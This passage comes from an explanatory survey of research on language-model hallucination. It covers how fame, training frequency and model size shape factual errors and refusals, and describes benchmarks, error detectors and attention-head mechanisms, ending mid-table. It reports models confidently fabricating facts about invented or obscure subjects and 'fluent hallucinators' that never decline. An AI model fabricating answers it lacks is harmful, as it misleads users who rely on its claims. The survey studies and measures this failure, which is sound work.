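On the ramp, quality rises steadily with model size and topic frequency, and models often name a real paper but get its year, journal or authors wrong. The share of Llama's references that were fully verified rose from 30% at 8 billion weights to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Near the ceiling, making a model larger adds little on popular topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score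 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far above the size of any model they tested.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by proposing that a network has to store more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with each other. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and more weights reduce the interference. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers did not derive the curve from it alone, and other explanations could produce a similar shape.

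Citation counts provide a finer test within topics. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Larger models get less-cited papers right, as one would expect if what a model remembers depends on how often it appeared in training.

The count of works is ambiguous because a topic with many papers repeats its central facts more often but also contains many more facts to remember. Smith and colleagues say that their measure does not separate the two effects. The same ambiguity applies to famous people. Ten thousand more articles about Curie might repeat her birthplace, Warsaw, ten thousand times and add hundreds of details that each appear once.

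### Choosing between two scientists

Counting wrong answers doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it. To address this, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used TrapQA in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its main part asks models to choose between two similar scientists. They started with 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and paired those with the most similar profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and asks whether this is Edward Witten or Albert Einstein. The answer is Witten.

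Hu and colleagues describe such errors with a "key-task" model. A key is a cue in the prompt, such as a name or the words "special relativity". A task is the relation that the cue leads the model to retrieve. The probability of an answer adds up over all pairs:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(key, task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, key, task)

Each pair starts with a weight equal to its frequency in pretraining text, which is how often the key occurs multiplied by how often that task goes with it. Under the paper's assumptions, the odds of the tempting wrong answer over the correct one are at least roughly the ratio of the two pairs' frequencies. Suppose "special relativity" leads to Einstein 10,000 times in the training text, and the pair that leads to the right answer occurs 50 times. The wrong answer is then favoured by at least roughly 200 to 1, even if the prompt says that the person did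 not formulate special relativity.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the prompt does not change the relative weights of the two pairs, which removes the evidence that should rule Einstein out. Hu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension that lets the prompt raise or lower each weight by up to a factor B. The frequency advantage then has to exceed B² for their result to hold. With B = 10, an advantage of 200 to 1 is still enough, but with B = 15 the threshold is 225, so the same advantage no longer guarantees the result.

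The experiment tested four models in eight settings on 2,925 questions. When the prompt gave only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat. Gemini helped write the questions, which may partly explain its lower error rate. When the prompt also included the scientists' profiles, error rates were at most 3.4%, and six settings produced no errors.

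Hu and colleagues also asked separately for the decisive fact about each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning set to low, got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors. As Calderon and colleagues found with recall, a model that can produce a fact for one question may not produce it for another.

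### When the wrong candidate is famous

If fame misled models, they should err more often when the wrong scientist is the better-known one. Hu and colleagues gave each scientist a fame score from the length of their Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its external links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions. Errors were rarer in those cases for all eight settings:

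| Model, at its lower reasoning setting | Errors when the wrong candidate was not the more famous | Errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | 9.5% |

Having at least one scientist in the top 1% for fame also lowered error rates in every setting. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models are not simply biased toward famous names. They think the errors come from associations between a person and a particular attribute, such as a university or a prize.

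Their results on the separate facts suggest why fame helps. To reject Einstein, a model needs the fact that he won the Nobel Prize, which appears in print very often, while to reject an obscure chemist it needs a detail that few people have written down. In all eight settings, a model that got just one of the two facts right erred more often when it missed the fact about the wrong candidate. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning erred 46% of the time when it missed that fact and 32% when it missed the other.

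TrapQA supplies two candidates and a fact that separates them, unlike a user who asks an open question about a celebrity, such as who Curie's landlady was. The result still rules out the claim that a famous name attracts the answer whatever the evidence. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim, which follows from the theory, that fame helps only with the facts people repeat. Based on the basketball data, models may still be slightly more confident in wrong answers about popular subjects.

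### Limits of counting

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in pretraining text, but the other studies relied on outside estimates, mostly from Wikipedia. Wikipedia is probably part of the models' training data, but a fact missing from it may appear on fan sites or in old newspapers. If Wikipedia gives a poor estimate of how often a fact appeared in training, the subject's popularity can explain some of the remaining variation in that frequency, since facts about popular subjects appear more often everywhere. A partial correlation would then attribute an effect of co-occurrence to popularity.

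A correlation also does not prove that more repetition caused more accurate answers, because famous films differ from obscure ones in language, age and the quality of what people write about them. Smith and colleagues note that the direct test would be to train models on text in which experimenters set each concept's frequency independently of model size. For famous people, the experiment would repeat a fact a fixed number of times and vary only how much other text mentions the person.

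Wikidata holds facts that somebody thought worth recording, such as directors, birthplaces and universities. It seldom records a celebrity's landlady or piano teacher, so question sets built from it contain few of the questions where the celebrity's popularity differs most from the corpus count for the fact.

The experiments also gave models little reason to decline. Smith and colleagues asked for exactly ten references and forbade commentary. Hu and colleagues told models to choose one of two names. Ni and colleagues dropped cases with no answer from the data for their confidence tests. The counts are evidence about which wrong answer a model gives and how probable it is, but they are weaker evidence about why a model answers about a celebrity and declines about a stranger, because these experiments mostly removed the choice to decline.

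## Controlled questioning: when models decline

To learn when a model declines, researchers have to let it decline and then count correct, wrong and declined replies separately. Older tests mostly counted errors. FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) splits a long reply into single claims and calculates how many of them the evidence supports, according to *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026). *WildHallucinations* (Wenting Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that models made more errors about subjects without a Wikipedia page, as summarized in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026).

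Newer models make few errors on well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models, without searching the web, had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long replies about such topics. But a model can have a low error rate because it has learned the facts or because it declines to answer when it hasn't. Fame clearly helps a model learn the facts, but an error rate doesn't show whether fame also makes the model decline less often when it lacks a fact.

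### Invented subjects

Invented names are the easiest to test, because any specific detail about them is false. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) cut real names and technical terms into pieces and recombined them. They then searched more than two trillion tokens of text and dropped every combination that appeared there. More than 60,000 remained, including the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the event "Delta Air train crash". They excluded people's names to avoid privacy problems. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged from each reply whether the tested model had declined to answer or treated the invented thing as real.

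Six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights treated the invention as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Their overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen also tested other models on a smaller set of 1,200 invented events, works and places:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What is it?" | "When was it?" | "Where was it?" |
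|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

The figures show how often each model failed to decline. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 5% of the names when asked whether the thing existed, but failed to decline 80% of the time when asked where it was. (The GPT-OSS figures leave out replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer.) The model can evidently tell that most of these names are unfamiliar, but it often answers anyway when the question assumes the thing exists.

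Questions about famous people also usually rest on a true premise. Adam Kalai wrote a dissertation, for example, so a model that cannot give its title should acknowledge that the dissertation exists and state that it does not know the title. Tests with invented subjects do not measure this skill, because a model can decline by saying that the subject does not exist.

Bigger models did not always decline more often. When asked where the invented things were located, Llama 3 70B failed to decline 36% of the time, compared with 4% for the 8B version. Qwen 3 32B failed to decline 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the 14B version. The small Llama model did well partly because it was cautious in general, since it also declined more often than most models when asked about real, common things.

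A reply that declines to answer can still contain fabricated details. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found specific claims about related things in 23 of them. In 11 of those 23, at least some of the added information was false or was about something that did not exist.

### Real subjects that few people write about

Questions about real but obscure subjects may be riskier than questions about invented ones. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented things and some about real things with little written about them. They used the same templates for real and invented artworks and research papers. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian",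 an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte.

Models declined to answer questions about the invented works more often, and gave more wrong answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real obscure work leaves some trace in the training text while an invented one leaves none. A trace gives the model a chance of guessing correctly, and training has rewarded guesses. The researchers did not measure the traces, so this is a hypothesis. The invented titles may also have sounded made up and so been easier to reject.

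Jung and Gonen concluded that models treat invented things much like rare real ones. They compared invented names with real names that appeared at most 15 times in their text collection, and with common names that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, how often models declined to answer about invented names correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare names and at 0.32 with the rate for common ones.

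The two results are compatible. A high correlation means that settings that make models decline more often on invented names also make them decline more often on rare ones. A model could decline on 80% of invented names and 50% of rare ones in one setting, and on 40% and 10% in another, and the correlation would still be high. The rare names were also probably rarer than a paper with 40 citations, whose title appears in many other papers.

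Jung and Gonen also sorted the declined replies by type. For common things, models more often accepted that the thing existed but did not give the requested date or place, for instance because they judged that it had none. For rare and invented things, models more often did something else, such as express doubt or suggest that the user had misspelled the name. Models can therefore decline to give one detail about a familiar subject. But many of these replies reject the question as inapplicable, which does not help with a question that has an answer, like the one about Kalai's title.

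### Well-known subjects

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, works, organizations and other subjects at every level of fame. Each question gave the subject's name and a short description, such as a person's job and field. The researchers told each model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. Another model judged whether each reply contained at least one specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the description. A subject's NameRank is the share of the 36 models whose replies passed this test.

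| Group | NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Invented people, tools and companies | about 0.01 |

Models often replied "unknown" for the groups at the bottom and almost never for those at the top. This is appropriate for a general question, since any model that knows who Geoffrey Hinton is should answer. The score does not measure whether the rest of the reply was true, so a 150-word biography with one correct fact and five invented ones would pass.

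The 36 models also fell into groups. Some often replied "unknown", while others, which Li and Shi call "fluent hallucinators", never did and always produced a confident biography. Over the whole dataset, 84,518 replies passed and 43,831 attempted an answer but failed, so about one in three attempted answers failed. The exact numbers depend on which model judges the replies. On a sample of 538 replies, GPT-5.1 passed 42% and Gemini passed 57%, although both ranked the groups in the same order.

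People at a famous organization can be much less well known than the organization itself. The company Perplexity scored 0.89, its founder Aravind Srinivas 0.75 and his co-founder Johnny Ho 0.28. Hardly any of the 36 models could state a fact about the GPT-5 authors, even though they worked on one of the best-known AI models in the world. A question about who did a particular job at a famous company will therefore often involve a familiar subject but require a fact the model lacks.

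Li and Shi also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two names they knew more about, and allowed them to answer "both equally" or "neither". The three models' rankings agreed closely (correlations of about 0.9). Among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with how well it had described them earlier, though each description was a single reply and so a noisy measure. When asked how much it knows about someone, a model seems to report how famous that person is.

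This did not make the models claim to know every famous name. In 109 comparisons, the model had failed to recognise the better-known name. The models chose that name in at most 9% of these cases and answered "neither" in 35% to 64%. However, the experiment tested only whether the models knew a subject at all. It did not include cases where a model knows a person well but lacks a particular fact about them.

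### The right subject with the wrong details

Robertson and colleagues picked random subjects from Wikidata and asked each of 25 models for an overview of about 200 words that had to include three particular facts. For Robin Williams, the facts were his occupation, place of birth and children. Software first checked whether the model had declined, then whether the overview matched the subject's Wikipedia description, and then whether each of the three facts was correct.

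| Model | Declined | Wrong subject, among replies that did not decline | Requested facts wrong or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |

The six commercial models in the table declined between 0.3% and 50% of the questions, but once they had the right subject, they got wrong or left out similar shares of the requested facts. GPT-5 mini declined half the questions, presumably the harder half, and still missed 28% of the facts in the rest. Whether these models decline seems to depend mainly on whether they recognize the subject.

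Larger models improved much more at identifying the subject than at giving the details. On average across the published figures, wrong-subject replies fell from 55% for the five smallest models to 13% for the ten commercial ones, while wrong or missing facts fell from 52% to 29%. Robertson and colleagues report that about 40% of the better models' replies had exactly one of the three facts wrong. These errors are hard to catch because the rest of the reply is accurate.

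The scoring inflates the fabrication figures because it counts a fact that the model leaves out the same as one it invents. A model that described Williams correctly but said it did not know his children's names would lose the point, just as if it had made the names up. Declining altogether earns one point out of three, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever a model would get more than one fact right on average.

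OpenAI has its own test of questions about people, PersonQA, which it built from publicly available facts. In its April 2025 system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave two figures for each model, how often it answered correctly and how often it hallucinated:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

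If all the replies that were neither right nor wrong were declined ones, o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% of the questions it did not get right, and o3 to 80%. The newer o3 held more facts about people than o1 but declined much less often when it lacked one. All three models are now old, and the figures do not separate famous people from lesser-known ones.

### Web search and longer reasoning

Web search almost solves the simplest case, a short question with one undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong.

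Longer answers remain difficult. The main part of one test has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist, if its details are wrong or if it does not support the claim. In programming, the whole reply counts as a hallucination if it contains any invented package or function.

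| Share that were hallucinations | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four fields | 54% | 38% | 60% | 30% |
| Law | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Research papers | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Programming | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |

On research papers, Fan and colleagues counted faulty references and unsupported content separately. With search, faulty references fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the cited sources still did not support 52% of GPT-5.2's claims and 30% of Claude's. Search finds a paper's title easily because many web pages repeat it. The details are often only in the full text, which may be a PDF that the model cannot open.

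The same difficulty probably affects rarely stated facts about famous people, which keyword search often missed in the tests by Maekawa and colleagues.

Jung and Gonen noticed that recent chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic often search before they answer, which helps them decline. Declining is easier when the subject is invented, because the search returns nothing. Jung and Gonen expect less benefit for rare subjects, where a search returns a few matches, and for languages other than English. Some hospitals and security agencies also cannot let a model search the web.

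Longer reasoning has less consistent effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46% of claims with no reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting. More reasoning also led both models to cite more sources and make more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Reasoning can also change how often a model declines. On the short questions about obscure and invented things, GPT-5.2 declined much more often with reasoning than without it, especially about the real obscure works. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. In the tests with invented names, GPT-OSS 20B with low reasoning failed to decline 80% of the "where" questions about imaginary events. Medium reasoning lowered that to 68%, which is still far too high.

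### Fewer errors, and a larger share of missing facts answered

A famous subject can produce fewer errors overall even if the model is much more likely to guess when it lacks a fact about that subject. The error rate is the product of two numbers:

error rate = share of facts missing × share of missing facts that the model answers anyway

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 1,000 questions about famous people and 1,000 about obscure ones. It answers correctly whenever it has learned the fact, and its guesses are always wrong.

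| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model holds | 900 | 200 |
| Facts it lacks | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 240 |
| Declined | 30 | 560 |
| Error rate | 7% | 24% |
| Share of missing facts answered | 70% | 30% |

The model's error rate is lower for famous people, and for most purposes it is more reliable about them. But when it lacks a fact about a famous person, it invents an answer 70% of the time. If a later version has learned 950 of the famous facts and guesses just as often when it lacks one, the error rate halves to 3.5% although the model is no better at declining.

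None of these tests directly measures that share for famous and obscure subjects. The closest evidence comes from Li and Shi, who divided 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 into ten groups by how often people viewed each event's Wikipedia article in the first year. From the least-viewed group to the most-viewed, the share of replies that passed rose from 61% to 95%, and the share that declined fell from 12% to 1%. The share that did neither therefore fell from 27% to 4%.

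The top group has so few failures that rounding matters, so it is safer to compare halves. Averaging the published rates gives this:

| Events | Passed | Declined | Answered but failed | Share of failures that were answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-viewed half | 67% | 10% | 23% | 71% |
| More-viewed half | 89% | 3% | 9% | 77% |

The pattern matches the made-up example. Failed answers are much rarer for the better-known events, but when a model does not recognise an event, it is slightly less likely to decline if the event is better known. The six-point difference is small and may have other causes. Many of the failed replies may be vague rather than false, since a reply that only repeats the description also fails. The title of a news event can also give the model enough to guess from. Most importantly, these models did not recognise the event, whereas a model that invents a title for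 Kalai's dissertation does recognise him.

A direct test would first establish which facts each model lacks about real subjects, both famous and obscure. The experimenters would then ask for those facts in an ordinary chat where the model is free to decline, and count how often it answers anyway. The questions would have to cover facts that few people write down. Otherwise, a large model will know too many of the answers about famous subjects for the comparison to work.

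## What the errors contain, for famous and obscure subjects

The content of an invented answer depends on how much the model has learned about the subject. For example, the three false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation all came from his field. When the model has learned nothing about a person, it has no field, period or colleagues to draw on, so the wording of the question and the form of the name shape the answer.

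Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated real recall from shortcuts in three older models, GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in" in its training text. It may give Kye Ji-Su's citizenship as South Korean because the name looks Korean. To collect clear cases of shortcuts, the researchers invented people and kept answers that ranked in a model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. They found more than 8,000 such answers for each model, so a model can answer consistently about a person who does not exist.

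Some correct answers come from the same shortcuts. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 sentences that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers had often used to study recall. They judged that the model probably relied on a shortcut in 510 of them, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised. Small models take similar shortcuts with scholarly references. One tested by Smith and colleagues used the surname "Smith" in references on every topic.

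### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

Cheang and colleagues studied this difference inside two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They left out country of citizenship, for example, because a model can often guess it from a name.

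A wrong answer counted as associated if blocking the subject's name shifted the model's prediction more than it did on average for correct answers. The shift was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if blocking the name leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they change more.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
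| Associated errors | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

Popularity changes the mix. These are the figures for Llama 3 8B, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Monthly Wikipedia views of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
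| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

The first three percentages in each row are shares of all replies in the band, including the correct ones. Unassociated errors made up 34% of replies about popular people and 71% of the errors about them. Associated errors are much more common for popular people than for obscure ones, but they are still a minority of the errors about popular people.

The cut-off probably makes that minority look smaller than it is. It is the average shift for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it, so an error can depend on the name as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated. Blocking the name also hides its spelling, so a model that guesses a father's surname from his daughter's would show a shift even if neither person appeared in its training data. Since the labels do not depend on content, an unassociated error about a celebrity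 may still look plausible.

### What detectors pick up

Many researchers have tried to catch errors by training a small classifier on a model's internal states, the numbers the network computes at each layer. Cheang and colleagues tested three such detectors along with three simpler methods. They trained each classifier on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, then tested it on 200 of each.

The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector rates a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

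| What the detector uses (Llama 3 8B) | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
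| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every method works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Results were similar for Mistral 7B. Training a detector on both kinds of error also lowered its score on unassociated errors, from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The internal states show why. For correct answers and associated errors, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt varied widely from one person to the next, with an average similarity of about 0.2 in a late layer (1 would mean that all the states pointed in the same direction). For unassociated errors the similarity was about 0.5, because the state contained little information about the person and mostly reflected the wording of the question. This similarity fits the idea that the model fills in a template for people it knows little about. A detector can learn to spot the shared pattern, but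 it has little to detect when the model has retrieved real information about a celebrity and drawn the wrong answer from it.

Training the model to decline also failed to separate associated errors from correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined on most new errors of that kind, but it also declined on 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

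### Where the plausible detail comes from

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, proposed a mechanism that could explain why the fabricated details are plausible. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Language models like this one have many attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the position where the next word will appear. The model's final score for each possible next token is approximately the sum of contributions from all its components, so the researchers could measure how much each head added to each candidate answer and which earlier word the information came from.

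Chughtai and colleagues describe "subject heads", which attend to the subject's name and raise the scores of particular attributes of it whatever the question. One raised the score of "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". They call this a misfire, but it differs from the misfire that stops a model from declining to answer. Relation heads attend to the question instead and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and another set of layers, the multilayer perceptrons, also raises the scores of answers of the right type. The correct answer usually scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

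The runners-up show what else these contributions push forward. The table gives the position of each candidate in the model's ranking of about 50,000 tokens:

| Prompt | First choice | Other answers of the right type | Other things linked to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester | Cambridge (2nd), Edinburgh (3rd) | computer science (14th), Bletchley Park (30th) |
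| Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of | Cambridge | Edinburgh (2nd), Manchester (3rd) | CBE (31st), cosmology (47th) |
| Michael Jordan plays in the league called the | NBA | NFL (10th), PGA (14th) | United States (7th), Chicago Bulls (40th) |

If the model had not learned that Turing worked at Manchester, it would presumably have answered Cambridge, where he studied, which would be a typical profile-consistent error. For Hawking, the model's second most likely answer is Edinburgh, which fits his country but has no special tie to him. A false detail about a famous person can therefore depend as much on the type of question as on the person.

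This is an extrapolation, because Chughtai and colleagues used only 106 hand-written prompts and kept only those for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers directly in Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J. They checked whether the right answer ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the information the network gathered at the subject's name. They called the mistake an enrichment error if it did not, and an extraction error if it did but later layers produced a different answer.

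Subjects in extraction errors were linked more strongly to the wrong answer than to the right one, with average strengths of 1.69 and 1.17. In enrichment errors both links were weaker, at 0.81 and 0.47. Yu and colleagues describe the subjects of enrichment errors as relatively unknown and the wrong answers as often nonsensical.

Extraction errors made up 78% of Llama 2's mistakes, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's, while Cheang's group classed only 16% of Llama 3's mistakes as associated. The two studies used different questions and different criteria for dividing errors, so these figures do not show how common each kind is in general. Their categories also do not match. In an extraction error, the model retrieves the right answer to some degree but gives a different one. A celebrity fact that the model never learned would count as an enrichment error, even though the model has a lot of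 information about the celebrity.

Later work supports the idea that several contributions add up, but suggests that the question has more control over the heads that read the name. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation altered which heads read the subject's name far more than changing the year did. When they removed what the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation had copied from the name, the model's correct first choice changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for comparable random heads.

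Heads that fetch the same attributes whatever the question are therefore unlikely to account for most of the recall in these models. Chughtai and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that the relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends to the name. Neither study rules out the other, since Niwa and colleagues did not look for misfires and used only questions that the models answered correctly.

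Their experiments with years may help explain why false details fit a person's era. They took the internal state at the subject's name from a prompt about one year and put it into the same prompt about another year. The score of the first year's answer rose, that of the second year's answer fell, and the scores of answers from other years barely changed. The year in a question thus shifts the model's information about the subject towards that period. If the model lacks the exact fact, its guess probably still comes from the right period.

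Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, also tested newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed. It was right about 90% of the time when given the full output of the attention heads, and about 65% of the time when given only what the heads had copied from the subject's name. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The information copied from the name therefore helps predict the relation, but less than the full output does. Part of that 65% may reflect only the type of subject, since a sentence about a film is more likely to concern its director than a birthplace.

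### One question about two people

This example works through the sum for a question whose answer the model lacks: "What was the surname of her first landlady in Paris?" "Her" refers to either Marie Curie or Tilda Varnock, the invented private person from the earlier grid. The scores below are made up, and the model chooses among only five candidates to keep the example simple.

The question's wording boosts each candidate answer by the same amount whether the subject is Curie or Varnock. Common French surnames get the largest boost, rarer surnames get less and a city gets none. Curie's name also boosts things linked with her, such as her physicist colleague Paul Langevin and her birthplace, Warsaw, but Varnock's name adds no boost.

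| Candidate | From the question | From Curie's name | Total for Curie | Total for Varnock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Dubois | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreau | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Warsaw | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The true surname | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The model turns the totals into probabilities with this formula:

P(candidate) = e^total ÷ the sum of e^total over all candidates

For Curie, "Langevin" gets 76%, "Dubois" and "Moreau" 10% each, and "Warsaw" and the true surname about 1% each. "Langevin" is both linked to Curie and the right type of answer, while "Warsaw" is strongly linked to Curie but the wrong type. For Varnock, "Dubois" and "Moreau" get 44% each, "Langevin" and the true surname 6% each, and "Warsaw" less than 1%.

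Both answers are false, but the one about Curie is tied to her life and has a high probability, while the one about Varnock is an ordinary surname that could belong to almost any landlady in Paris. Cheang and colleagues found the same contrast in their models, which concentrated probability on a few candidates for correct answers and associated errors, and spread it over many for unassociated errors.

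At this point, a chat model would often decline to answer about Varnock. If it does not, and the user asks for a whole biography, it generates her job, birthplace and school in the same way. Each invented detail becomes part of the text that the model continues, so once it has written that she was born in Leeds, it is more likely to write that she studied at the University of Leeds. The resulting biography is coherent, but nearly everything in it is false.

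### Signs that separate the two kinds

A reader cannot block the flow of information inside a commercial model but can look for outward signs.

| Check | Profile-consistent error | Wholesale invention |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the other details in the reply | Most are true of the subject | Few or none match any record |
| Look up the suspect name, place or title | It is often real and connected with the subject in another way | It is generic, or nothing links it to the subject |
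| Ask the same question several times in new chats | The same answer tends to return | The answer tends to change |
| Put a different, invented name in the question | The answer changes field, country or period | The answer stays much the same |

The third check, repeating the question, is based on the test with five sampled answers. That test separated unassociated errors from correct answers quite well (0.84) but associated errors poorly (0.62). The check can mislead, because the old models in the tests with invented people gave consistent answers when the name or wording suggested one. Repetition is more informative for dates of birth and parents' names, which a model can seldom guess from a name.

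*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right when the question is reworded from wrong answers that recur in every wording. If a new wording brings out the right answer, the model had the fact and failed to produce it. If the model never learned the fact, rewording can help only by luck. A user who gets two different answers still has to find out which one, if either, is true. In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name. The wrong answer stayed ahead of the right one in 86% of attempts for enrichment errors but only 45% for extraction errors.

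Uncertainty is a less dependable sign. Yu and colleagues write that their models were less certain when making enrichment errors, but in their published averages, entropy (a measure of uncertainty based on how widely the probability is spread) was slightly lower for enrichment errors, at 4.54, than for extraction errors, at 4.76.

### Which kind is harder to notice, and which does more harm

Profile-consistent errors are harder for software to detect, as the detector scores show, and experts can miss them too. Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct statement, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught in Chicago, which is probably why the sentence looked right.

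On the other hand, a famous subject has biographers, fans and an encyclopedia article, so somebody can usually check a claim about it. Checking is harder for the rarely stated details that models are most likely to lack, because a keyword search often misses them too. For an obscure person, a reader may find nothing at all, which is a reason for doubt but does not show which details are false.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors would get past a detector. At one setting, detectors caught 87% of unassociated errors and 60% of associated ones. Applied to 1,000 replies in each popularity band, those rates give:

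| Per 1,000 replies | Highest band | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| Associated errors made | 140 | 10 |
| Associated errors missed | 56 | 4 |
| Unassociated errors made | 340 | 940 |
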